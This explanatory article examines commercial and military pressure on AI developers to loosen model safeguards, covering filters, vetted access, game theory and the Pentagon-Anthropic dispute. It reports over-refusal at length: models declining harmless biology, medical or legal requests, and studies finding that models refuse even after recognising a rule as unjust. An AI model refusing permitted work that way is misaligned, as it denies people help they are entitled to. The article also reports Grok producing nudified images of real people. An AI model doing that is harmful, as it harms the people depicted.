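# Competition to Loosen the Safeguards on Existing AI Models

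## What safeguards are, and how competing to loosen them differs from competing to build stronger models

A safeguard on an AI model is anything that limits what the finished model will do for a user. Some safeguards are trained into the model, so that it tends to decline certain requests. Others are applied outside it, such as filters, written rules, contract terms, and checks on who may log in. Companies that sell models and governments that buy them often have reasons to want looser limits, and when one supplier loosens them, its rivals may feel pressure to follow. This is competition over permissiveness, meaning how much a model, as supplied to a given user, will do that stricter safeguards would block. It exists alongside the better-known capability race, in which developers compete to build stronger models first.

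The two kinds of competition are easy to confuse. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, from March 2026, presents two decisions that the US developer Anthropic made within days of each other as one story. Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay developing or releasing a dangerous model, which concerns the pace of building. But it refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, which concerns what uses it permits.

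### How a finished model comes to have safeguards

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer adjusts by running enormous amounts of text through the model. This first stage, pretraining, takes weeks or months on tens of thousands or more specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining gives the model broad abilities but almost no restraint. A model that has only been pretrained will continue whatever text it receives, including a request for help with a poison. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training text, but if they later want to change what they left out, they have to repeat much of the training.

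A model learns restraint after pretraining, through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. A developer can supply answers for the model to imitate, or score the model's own attempts and adjust the weights to favour those that score well. If the examples reward declining dangerous requests, the model learns to decline them, and often to decline requests that merely resemble them. A reply that declines a request is called a refusal, and the refusal rate is the share of a stated set of requests that the model declines. Only someone who holds the weights can change this safeguard. Fine-tuning needs much less computing power than pretraining, but it takes plenty of human labour. Its effects are hard to confine to one topic, so a careful developer tests the whole model again afterwards.

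Another safeguard is the filter, which engineers usually call a classifier. It is a smaller AI system that reads the request, the answer or both, and stops whatever looks dangerous. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival's. When a filter catches a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead.

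Input filters can account for a large share of the refusals that seem to come from a model. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six models 7,664 test prompts and traced each refusal to its source. With Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's input filter blocked 794 prompts and the model itself declined 790, so about half of the refused prompts never reached the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 146 such blocks, and two smaller models had none. Opus 5 would presumably have declined some of the blocked prompts anyway, but a large part of its refusal rate still depends on a filter that Anthropic can replace without changing the model.

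Two episodes from the summer of 2026 show how long it takes to replace a filter. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls after learning of a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, which led Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a stricter filter and resumed sales on 1 July, accepting that the new filter would block more harmless coding requests. In August it made the model's biology filter less restrictive. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes several weeks of work in which staff rewrote the filter's rules, took comments from experts, produced new training data from the rules, retrained the filter, and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. Blocks on biology questions fell by about 85%. Both jobs took weeks because the company wanted the filters to keep catching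 dangerous requests. Switching a filter off or turning down its sensitivity requires none of that work and should take minutes.

The remaining layers are rules about people. A usage policy is the supplier's written statement of what customers may use a model for, and the supplier can rewrite it alone with only some legal drafting. A contract with a large customer can set different terms from the usage policy, but both sides must agree to any change. Access controls determine who can use the model. One form is vetted access, in which a supplier gives a less restricted version only to users it has checked. Checking users takes staff time, but access can change quickly. On 12 June, the government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and the company cut off every Fable 5 customer that day.

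Developers stack these layers deliberately. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the strategy as defence in depth, with safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of one does less damage. With several layers, a supplier can also loosen one and truthfully say that the others are still in place.

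Most of this assumes a hosted model, which runs on its developer's or a cloud provider's computers, so the supplier can change its safeguards at any time. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the weights as a file. As the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, explains, anyone with enough computing power can run that file, adapt it and pass it on, and nobody can recall it. The developer may publish a filter alongside the weights, but users can leave it out. The model's trained refusals are part of the weights, but anyone who has the weights can change those refusals by fine-tuning the model.

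### Permission, willingness and ability

Whether a model does a task depends on permission, willingness and ability, which arguments about safeguards often confuse. Permission comes from the law, the usage policy and the contract. Willingness is shorthand for whether the model does the task when a user asks, given its training and any filters around it. Ability is what the model could do with every safeguard off.

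A model may refuse requests that its user has every right to make. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models that a court or law office could run on its own machines, and found that telling a model about the user's legal authority could make it refuse more often. A model may also do what the rules forbid. Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a ban in the terms does not stop the model from helping. In June 2026 the company added safeguards that make Fable 5 less effective at such work. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the company's notice that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

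Safeguards can lower a model's test scores even when the underlying model is unchanged. Anthropic sells one underlying model at two safeguard levels, as Fable to the public and as Mythos to vetted users. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports scores of 55.8% for the public version and 60.9% for the vetted one on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test. The most likely reason for the difference is that the public version's filters send some tasks to a weaker model. On a test of computer use, tasks in which the safeguards intervened scored zero. A buyer who sees only the score cannot tell whether a model is weak or restricted, and a supplier can raise a published score by loosening a filter as well as by training a better model.

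*Blind Refusal* (Pattison and Manuali, 2026) offers another way to separate a model's capability from its safeguards. The study asked 18 model configurations for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority or open to a fair exception. The models refused 75.4% of the time. In 57.5% of cases they engaged with the reasons that undermined the rule but still declined to help. The models could often recognise a bad rule, but this had little visible effect on whether they refused.

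### Why fewer refusals are not always less safe

Over-refusal is declining a legitimate request. When a model does this, a nurse asking about a toxin, or an engineer checking her own company's software for security flaws, gets a worse answer or none, and may move to a supplier with weaker safeguards overall.

Over-refusal varies enormously with the model and the questions, so a refusal rate means very little without the list of requests behind it. *RefusalBench* (2026) put biology research prompts to several models. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% of the time, and 91.7% of the time on the prompts classed as benign, while Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% of the time. The wording mattered almost as much as the supplier. Amazon's Nova Pro went from 0.6% to 86.7% when the researchers changed the framing of the prompts. Jordan's figures also vary with the test set. On XSTest, an older collection of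 harmless prompts that look dangerous, all six models wrote refusals to fewer than 3%. On the newer FalseReject, the rates ran from 15.2% to 45.2%.

Some over-refusal is deliberate. No filter separates dangerous requests from harmless ones perfectly, so a supplier that wants to miss few dangerous ones sets its filter to also block a band of requests that are probably fine. Anthropic calls this band the safety margin, and made it unusually wide for Fable 5. A supplier can refuse less in two ways. It can narrow the margin with the same filter, which lets through more harmless requests but also some additional dangerous ones. Or it can build a filter, or train a model, that distinguishes the two better, which can let through more harmless requests without letting through more dangerous ones. Jordan offers a rough example of this better discrimination. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 27.1% of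 the harmless prompts in FalseReject and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini refused 36.7%, yet both refused 97.4% of the harmful prompts in StrongREJECT.

It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a filter has become more precise or looser. Anthropic described the August change to its biology filter as an improvement in precision, while The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* reported it as a loosening of guardrails. Settling the question would require knowing how many dangerous requests got through before and after the change, but Anthropic's announcement gave only the 85% cut in blocks and an assurance that the filter would "still generally trigger" on harmful content. For the September release of Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported about 60% fewer interventions from its cybersecurity filters. It attributed the drop partly to greater precision and partly to its decision to let the public version search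 for software vulnerabilities, which it had previously blocked.

### Two kinds of competition compared

Publishing weights has its own column in the table below because, apart from its low cost, it has almost nothing in common with other ways of loosening safeguards.

| | Building a stronger model | Loosening a hosted model | Publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a move | Hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model from scratch | Very little for a rule or a setting; weeks of staff work for a retrained filter | Almost nothing once the model exists, apart from lost control and perhaps lost sales |
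| Time it takes | Months | Minutes to weeks | One upload |
| Can the developer undo it? | In part: it can withdraw the model, but rivals have seen what is possible | Yes, sometimes within a day, though answers already given stay out in the world | No |
| Can rivals see it? | Yes, at launch | Often only by testing, and hardly at all if the change is in a private contract | Yes, at once |
| Where the risk arises | In new abilities, some of them poorly understood | In existing abilities that reach more people or more purposes | In existing abilities, in copies that no supplier oversees |

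Loosening a filter takes little money or time, so a supplier can match a rival's looser filter within days, whereas matching a stronger model takes months. Laws and company policies that apply when a developer trains or launches a new model may not cover a loosened filter, because it involves no new model.

A supplier that loosens the safeguards on a hosted model too far can tighten them again, and Anthropic's stricter filter in June showed that this can be done in under three weeks. Being able to reverse the change also makes it easier to try. If a developer has published a model's weights, it can release a stricter version later, but everyone who prefers the old one can keep using it.

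Visibility may matter most for whether competitors can hold each other to any commitment. Suppliers announce new models and publish their scores, but a change to a filter setting comes with neither. The hidden safeguards that Willison described show that a supplier can change what a model does for some customers without notifying them at the moment of use. Hiding a loosening would be no harder. The detection lag is the time between a supplier loosening its safeguards and its rivals finding out, and a supplier that expects a long lag has more to gain from loosening first.

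The two competitions also affect each other. The more capable a model is, the more dangerous it is to loosen its safeguards. Strict safeguards, in turn, can speed up the capability race. For example, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5 so that it could release the model immediately, and estimated that the alternative was a delay of weeks or months.

### The prisoner's dilemma

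Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard explanation for why companies would loosen safeguards that they would all prefer to keep. It starts from payoffs. A payoff is how much an outcome is worth to a player, all things considered.

Suppose two companies sell equally able models, and each must choose between strict and loose filters without knowing what the other will do. If both stay strict, they share the market and misuse is rare. If only one loosens, customers tired of refusals move to it, and the strict company gets the worst possible result. If both loosen, they share the market as before, but each faces more misuse and more trouble from regulators.

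A company that loosens its safeguards wins customers if its rival stays strict and stops losing them if its rival loosens. Each company therefore does better by loosening whatever the other does, but when both loosen, both end up worse off than if both had stayed strict. Both loosening is an equilibrium, meaning that neither company can do better by changing its own choice alone. This situation is a prisoner's dilemma, which requires that T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for loosening alone, R for both staying strict, P for both loosening and S for staying strict alone.

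*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tests how AI models choose in such games, classes capability races as prisoner's dilemmas. Its example is a defence minister deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. The paper also found that more than one game usually fits the same risk. The 604 AI risks it judged to involve strategic interaction fitted an average of three games each.

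Competition over permissiveness is a prisoner's dilemma only if the payoffs fall in the required order, and there are at least two reasons they might not. First, if the public bears most of the harm from misuse, the companies may be content for both to loosen their safeguards. Second, customers may punish a company that loosens. The Pentagon dispute of early 2026 gives evidence in both directions. Axios reported that OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks hours after the Defense Department cut off Anthropic, as the dilemma predicts. But in the days that followed, Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts.

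## Why companies relax refusals in the models they host

The prisoner's dilemma between two suppliers depends on customers leaving when they tire of refusals. In the commercial argument for loosening safeguards, a user whose request is declined takes it to a rival, gets an answer, and stays there. The first supplier sees its usage fall, hears complaints that its model is preachy, and relaxes the safeguards. Researchers have good evidence that refusals annoy people and some evidence that refusals end conversations, but almost no evidence that people then move to a rival.

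### What a refusal costs a supplier

Whether refusals drive users away is hard to measure, because people who send risky requests tend to leave early whatever the model replies. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, got round this by using the randomness in language models' output, which means the same model will sometimes refuse a prompt and sometimes answer it. Kireyev compared users who happened to get a refusal with users who sent very similar prompts and got an answer, and checked whether each user sent another message. The conversations came from two public collections and covered 15 models.

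Thirteen combinations of model and dataset had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by between 2.9 and 17.4 percentage points. In the other six, it had no clear effect. Adjusting for how risky the prompts were sometimes changed the result a lot. For Koala-13B, an early chatbot, it reduced the gap from 21 points to 3.

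The 17-point loss, large enough to worry any supplier, was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The January 2024 version lost 9.8 points, and the estimate for the later GPT-4.1 mini was 0.2, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In one pool of GPT-3.5 users, 78% of the messages people typed after a refusal retried or escalated the same request, so some people treat a refusal as an obstacle to get past. Both collections come from sites popular with enthusiasts and testers, and someone who stops writing may have switched to a rival or just taken a break.

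Users also rate refusals poorly. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous models and vote for the better reply, Pasch (2025), cited by Kireyev, found that refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of comparisons, against 36% for ordinary replies. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated correct answers, invented answers and refusals. Refusals satisfied them least, even though they recognised that the invented answers were less accurate than the correct ones. The system in that study said only that it was unable to answer and did not refuse for safety reasons, but the result suggests that people prefer any answer to none. A developer that trains its models on user ratings will therefore tend to train refusals out, even if nobody at the company is thinking about competitors.

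Changing how a model refuses can make its refusals less annoying. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), users reacted worst to flat refusals and most mildly to partial answers. A supplier can therefore recover some goodwill by declining more helpfully, without permitting anything new.

None of this work follows people from one service to another, and nobody seems to have published figures on how many subscribers cancel, or start using a rival's product, because of refusals. In the closest result, Li and colleagues (2020), whom Kireyev also cites, found that a single failure to make progress came before about 45% of long-term abandonments of a banking chatbot. But a banking chatbot misunderstanding a customer is very different from a general model declining a request.

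Suppliers can use their own logs to measure how much usage they lose to refusals, and Kireyev's method does this for about 30 cents per 1,000 conversations. They have no equally cheap way to measure the harm from answers they should have refused, because that harm usually happens later, to somebody else. A product team that relies on its measurements will therefore see the usage lost to refusals more clearly than the harm prevented, and may relax refusals even if few users ever leave.

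Switching probably matters more among businesses that build products on somebody else's model. Companies that run companion apps and customer-service bots reach the model through a fixed connection and cannot adjust how often it refuses, so their main remedy is to change supplier. Refusals matter even more in automated work because, as *RefusalBench* points out, a refusal at any step of a research pipeline stops the whole job. In a protein-design test that the paper cites, three of six leading models refused every task, so a laboratory using one of those three would have reason to switch.

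### Whether newer models refuse less

Across successive models, measured refusal rates have risen on some subjects and fallen on others. If the loss of users were the main influence on safeguards, refusals should fall with each new model.

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues. *HealMed* (2026) counted refusals of medical questions in nine languages. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) used 166 prompts from 32 categories that leading models usually decline, and its own model refused least of all those tested. *RefusalBench* tested three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus on the same 141 biology research prompts, and the table gives the results for the 47 harmless ones.

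| Requests | Older version | Newer version | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text on social issues (Dai and colleagues) | GPT-4.1: 3.9% refused | GPT-5: 1.2% refused | Fell |
| Medical questions (*HealMed*) | GPT-4o: 0.44% refused | GPT-5.4: 0.06% refused | Fell |
| Commonly refused requests (*Hermes 4 Technical Report*) | GPT-4o: score of 17.67 | GPT-5: score of 11.34 | Rose (a lower score generally means more refusals) |
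| Biology research, harmless prompts only (*RefusalBench*) | Claude Opus 4.5: 32.9% refused | Claude Opus 4.7: 76.6% refused | Rose |

The two drops in refusals are less impressive than they look. On the medical questions, refusals fell from about 16 to about 2 in 3,600 answers. On the Wikipedia text, 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 first-round refusals cited the passage's length. Dai and colleagues doubted that explanation because the model repeated other long passages, but much of the drop may still have little to do with safeguards.

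The rise in Claude's refusals is large, but it brought no gain in catching dangerous requests on this test. All three Opus versions refused every prompt in the riskiest group, which concerned toxins and tightly regulated pathogens. Of the 23 prompts that only Opus 4.7 refused, 21 were harmless. Anthropic was not trying to win back frustrated biologists with Opus 4.7, although it later relaxed the biology filter on Fable 5.

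A different test found the opposite trend for Claude. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared older and newer models that handle images as well as text. It found substantially fewer default refusals in the newer GPT and Claude models, and slightly more in a newer model from the Chinese Qwen family. Most of these results fit a pattern in which suppliers have cut refusals on everyday, medical and political questions, where a refusal annoys many people and protects few, and have kept or increased them where the possible harm is serious.

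Refusal rates can also fall because models give partial answers instead of refusing. A partial answer does not count as a refusal, even when it leaves out everything dangerous. OpenAI announced that GPT-5 would refuse outright less often, and *RefusalBench* found that nine of 18 leading models often gave hedged, partial answers to its riskiest prompts.

Some changes in refusals look unrelated to lost customers and may have political causes. In the second half of August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for Wikipedia text on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing some text on abortion, just as Texas legislators passed a bill on mailed abortion pills. OpenAI announced neither change. Dai and colleagues could only suggest political causes, but the timing makes them plausible.

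### OpenAI's looser rules and its adult mode

OpenAI has the most complete public record of a company relaxing its refusals. In February 2025 it revised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, to give more weight to what it called "intellectual freedom". Under the revision, models should not avoid a subject merely because it is controversial. Dai and colleagues note that the revision came shortly after a change of US president. In July the new administration announced that the federal government would contract only for language models that were "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". Politics is at least as good an explanation for the February revision as the loss of users.

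Commercial motives became more visible later that year. In August the parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and in September the company added parental controls. By October, according to a New York Times report that Gizmodo summarises, OpenAI executives had declared a "code orange", saying that ChatGPT faced intense competition and that the safer version was not connecting with users. They set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Around the same time, OpenAI announced that it would relax some restrictions, give ChatGPT more personality, and allow erotica for verified adults.

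This episode comes closest to showing a company loosening its rules for commercial reasons. Executives linked a safer product to weak engagement, and the company announced looser rules at about the same time. But the phrase "not connecting" could just as easily refer to a colder tone as to refusals, and the account contains no report that refused users had switched to a rival.

The pressure increased in December, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red". In *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, Goldman (2025) attributes the alarm to Google's new Gemini 3 model, which had done well on tests of reasoning, mathematics and code, and to Gemini's growth to 650 million monthly users. Gizmodo reports that the improvements promised in OpenAI's memo included a chatbot able to answer a wider range of questions. Goldman does not suggest that Google had caught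 up by refusing less, and Google had a stronger model. A supplier that falls behind on capability can still respond by loosening refusals, which is quicker than building a better model.

On 3 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, an update to ChatGPT's most-used model. OpenAI said in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) that it reduced refusals because of feedback that the previous version refused questions it could have answered safely, or sounded preachy. Its example is a request for help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot. OpenAI faults the older answer for a lengthy preamble about what the model could not do. But the older model also declined to help anyone hit a real target at long range, while the new one offered to work out the launch angle for a given distance. The example is innocuous, and most people asking would prefer the new answer, but it still shows a change in what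 the model will do, which OpenAI presented mainly as a change in manner.

OpenAI's plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT was bolder, and it failed. In August 2025 Altman said that OpenAI tried to resist products that could "juice growth or revenue" at the expense of its mission. When asked for an example, he said the company had not put a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT, Fortune (2025) reports. Two months later he announced the adult mode, on the principle that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults". The company delayed it twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Critics feared that a sexual chatbot would encourage unhealthy attachments and expose minors to sexual material, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by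 Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*.

OpenAI's own explanations were milder. When it delayed the launch, a spokesperson said other work was a higher priority for more users, as quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. After shelving the feature, the company said it first wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). In September 2026 the plan still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

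### Grok as the less restricted chatbot

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made loose safeguards a selling point. When it announced its chatbot Grok in November 2023, it advertised that Grok would answer "spicy" questions that most other AI systems rejected. By 2026 TechSpot could describe Grok as famed for its "Spicy mode" and for less strict guardrails than ChatGPT's.

Tests only partly support this reputation. On the prompts in the *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, Grok 4 refused much less than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, scoring 51.3 against their 24.23 and 11.34. But on biology, *RefusalBench* found that the later Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% of the riskiest group of prompts and just 3.0% of harmless ones. It also refused, on every attempt, all 15 prompts that the researchers had written to be plainly dangerous. Of the 19 models tested, it was the best at telling harmless biology from risky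 biology.

Grok's safeguards on images were much weaker. Around the start of 2026, people used it to "nudify" pictures of real people, including children, as Thurrott recounts. Grok could post its images directly on X, Musk's social network, so many of them were public. In January, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened formal investigations of X, and a woman sued xAI after users altered her photographs. By mid-January, X had announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

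Governments and the publicity around them forced this reversal, and there is no sign that a loss of customers did. The case may also have discouraged other companies. OpenAI dropped its adult mode about two months later, and Thurrott connects the two, although the objections inside OpenAI were about sexual conversation, not altered photographs.

### Selling looser safeguards to selected users

When a supplier loosens a filter for everyone, both security engineers and criminals benefit. Vetted access separates them by requiring organisations to apply, and the supplier checks each applicant's identity and purpose before approving it. Because the supplier hosts the model, it can withdraw access later.

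On 9 November 2026, Anthropic again released the same underlying model in two versions. The public version, Claude Fable 5.2, has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards. OpenAI also runs programmes for cybersecurity users.

Relaxing refusals makes commercial sense because over-refusal most harms professionals whose ordinary work resembles misuse. A protein-design laboratory whose harmless requests Opus 4.7 refused three times out of four has a strong reason to leave, and is probably a valuable customer. If Anthropic can offer that laboratory a less restricted version, it loses less business by keeping the public version strict.

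Limiting a less restricted model to approved users has weaknesses. Students, independent researchers and small firms may not pass the checks, and they can still turn to a rival's looser public model or download a modified copy of a published one. Suppliers could also start competing over how easily they approve applicants. Outsiders would find that harder to detect than a looser public filter, because anyone can send test prompts to a public model but only the supplier knows whom it has approved and why. A criminal who gains access to an approved account can also use the less restricted model.

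Age checks apply the same idea to ordinary consumers. In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a system that estimates users' ages. On 18 August it launched a version of ChatGPT for ages 13 to 17, with tighter limits on self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and sexual content. The adult mode would have used age checks to permit more. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that the teen version proves OpenAI could protect adults better and chooses not to. The teen version does prove that OpenAI could apply tighter limits to everyone, but whether it should is less clear, because a limit on violent content that suits a 14-year-old would be over-refusal for a crime novelist.

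### When strictness pays

Claude's rise up Apple's download chart after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the usual example of customers rewarding restraint, is weak evidence about how they respond to refusals. Axios gave no download figures, and a few days at the top of the chart during a burst of publicity do not show how many people stayed. More importantly, Anthropic had refused the military, not the people who downloaded Claude, so they gave nothing up. A user could admire Anthropic for turning down surveillance work and still leave if Claude refused to discuss a drug interaction.

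There is also little evidence that business customers are a steadier source of demand for caution, though one would expect them to be, because an employer may have to answer for what a chatbot tells its staff or clients. TechInformed reports that OpenAI made GPT-5.3 Instant the default for consumers but left it switched off in business and education workspaces until an administrator enabled it. OpenAI gave no reason, and the decision may only reflect that large organisations often want to test any new model before their staff use it. Other businesses, such as companion apps and biology laboratories, lose money when a model refuses. Businesses in general seem to want control over how readily a model refuses, which some will use to make it stricter and others to loosen it.

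Companies benefit more reliably from strict refusals when harm is visible and people can tell which company is responsible. The Grok images were public, had identifiable victims and came from a known product, so regulators and lawyers could act quickly. Sexual material involving children is the extreme case, because a mainstream company has nothing to gain by permitting it. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes a new tool for detecting such material, which the company released in November 2026 after a year of reducing other refusals.

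Companies are also more likely to keep a refusal when people other than the refused user can influence the decision. Adults who wanted erotica from ChatGPT would presumably have paid for it, but OpenAI's staff, advisers and investors opposed offering it. Parents and schools have similar influence over products for teenagers.

Customer demand gives a company the least reason to keep its safeguards strict when the users it refuses are the ones paying and any harm would fall on strangers who never learn which model helped. Much of the misuse of AI for hacking fits this description, and help with biological weapons could too. Yet Anthropic has kept its strictest public safeguards in these areas, so something other than customer demand must be sustaining them. Fear of government action is a plausible reason. In June 2026, a single gap in Fable 5's cybersecurity filter cost Anthropic nearly three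 weeks of sales, probably more than it would have lost by annoying a few programmers with refusals.

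## Military contracts that ask for fewer restrictions

The US government frightened Anthropic into tightening a safeguard on Fable 5, but governments that buy models may want looser safeguards. A defence ministry has more leverage than a biologist who dislikes a refusal and can only complain or leave, because it can tell every supplier which terms it will accept and give the work to whoever agrees. The US Defense Department did this in early 2026, and also tried to punish the one large supplier that refused.

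### The January 2026 strategy memo

Secretary Pete Hegseth set out an AI strategy for the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, in a memo on 9 January (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the Department must use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications. He gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every Department contract for AI services. Such a clause lets a government use a model for anything the law allows, even if the supplier's usual policy forbids it.

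Hegseth's reason was that he expected military AI to be a race for the foreseeable future, and he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how reliably a model does what people intend. He did not estimate either risk, and the balance surely depends on the task, since a clumsy supply report does little harm but a misidentified target may kill civilians. The memo covers both chatbots for three million staff and the planning and execution of strikes.

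Other instructions in the memo weaken suppliers' bargaining power without mentioning safeguards. Hegseth wanted the latest models in service within 30 days of their public release and made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. That schedule leaves little time to test how a model's safeguards behave in military work. He told programme managers to build systems with parts they can swap quickly, which makes it easier to replace one company's model with another's. He also tied future funding mainly to how much people use a system and how much it helps their mission, and a model that refuses often will presumably do badly on both measures.

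### The break with Anthropic

The Pentagon had made the same demand of Anthropic before Hegseth wrote the memo. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build military prototypes. Much of what the public knows about the later dispute comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

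US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had a dedicated version, Claude Gov. Its usage policy was already looser than the commercial one. For example, it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision.

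In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's place on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing.

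Meanwhile, Anthropic's rivals were joining the platform. Gizmodo reports that it already included tailored versions of xAI's and Google's models when OpenAI announced on 9 February that ChatGPT would be available there too. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) describes months of deliberation inside OpenAI over whether its employees would accept the deployment. The Pentagon had also asked OpenAI to allow "all lawful uses", which would prevent the company from setting its own limits.

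Hegseth could therefore point to alternatives when he met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to all lawful uses. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later noted that these threats conflicted, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

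Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then banned companies that do business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI reached an agreement to supply classified networks, a deal its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called "definitely rushed". Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. On 4 March his under secretary for research, Emil Michael, was still sending Amodei draft contract language, and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

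### Why one buyer had so much influence

In the game between two suppliers, a company that stays strict alone loses customers to its rival. The government's measures against Anthropic made that loss much worse. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the maximum value of its two-year contract. The company made this estimate for a lawsuit and had a strong incentive to make it large, but the damage did spread beyond the military. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration.

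Other suppliers could see that they risked losing far more than a defence contract if they refused similar terms. Rivals didn't need to offer looser terms to take Anthropic's place, because the buyer had already written the terms and only needed companies to sign them. In the consumer market, by contrast, each supplier has to guess how much permissiveness its customers want.

The government's power over Anthropic was still limited because the government wanted the company's product. In April, Anthropic briefed officials on its new model, Mythos, and news reports cited in Lin's order said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) summarises Wall Street Journal reporting that the US military also used Claude in its bombing of Iran after Hegseth's ban, including to identify targets.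 A supplier can be stricter when its model is hard to replace than when there are several close substitutes, which gives a cautious company a reason to keep its models more capable than its competitors'.

### What each company agreed to

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks. DW initially reported seven suppliers, with Anthropic left out. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* lists eight: SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Pentagon described the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use".

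The public has no complete, unredacted contract for any of these deployments. The terms in the table come from sources of very different quality.

| Supplier | Uses allowed | Control the supplier keeps | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms it offered) | Most military uses, but no mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | A promise from the buyer, with no technical means to enforce it | Undisputed court findings |
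| OpenAI | Lawful uses, minus three exclusions that OpenAI describes: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions | Cloud-only deployment, its own filters, and cleared staff who stay involved | OpenAI's statements and a redacted contract |
| Google | Lawful operational use | Unclear; Google reportedly has a duty to help adjust safety settings | Pentagon announcement; for the duty, only leaks |
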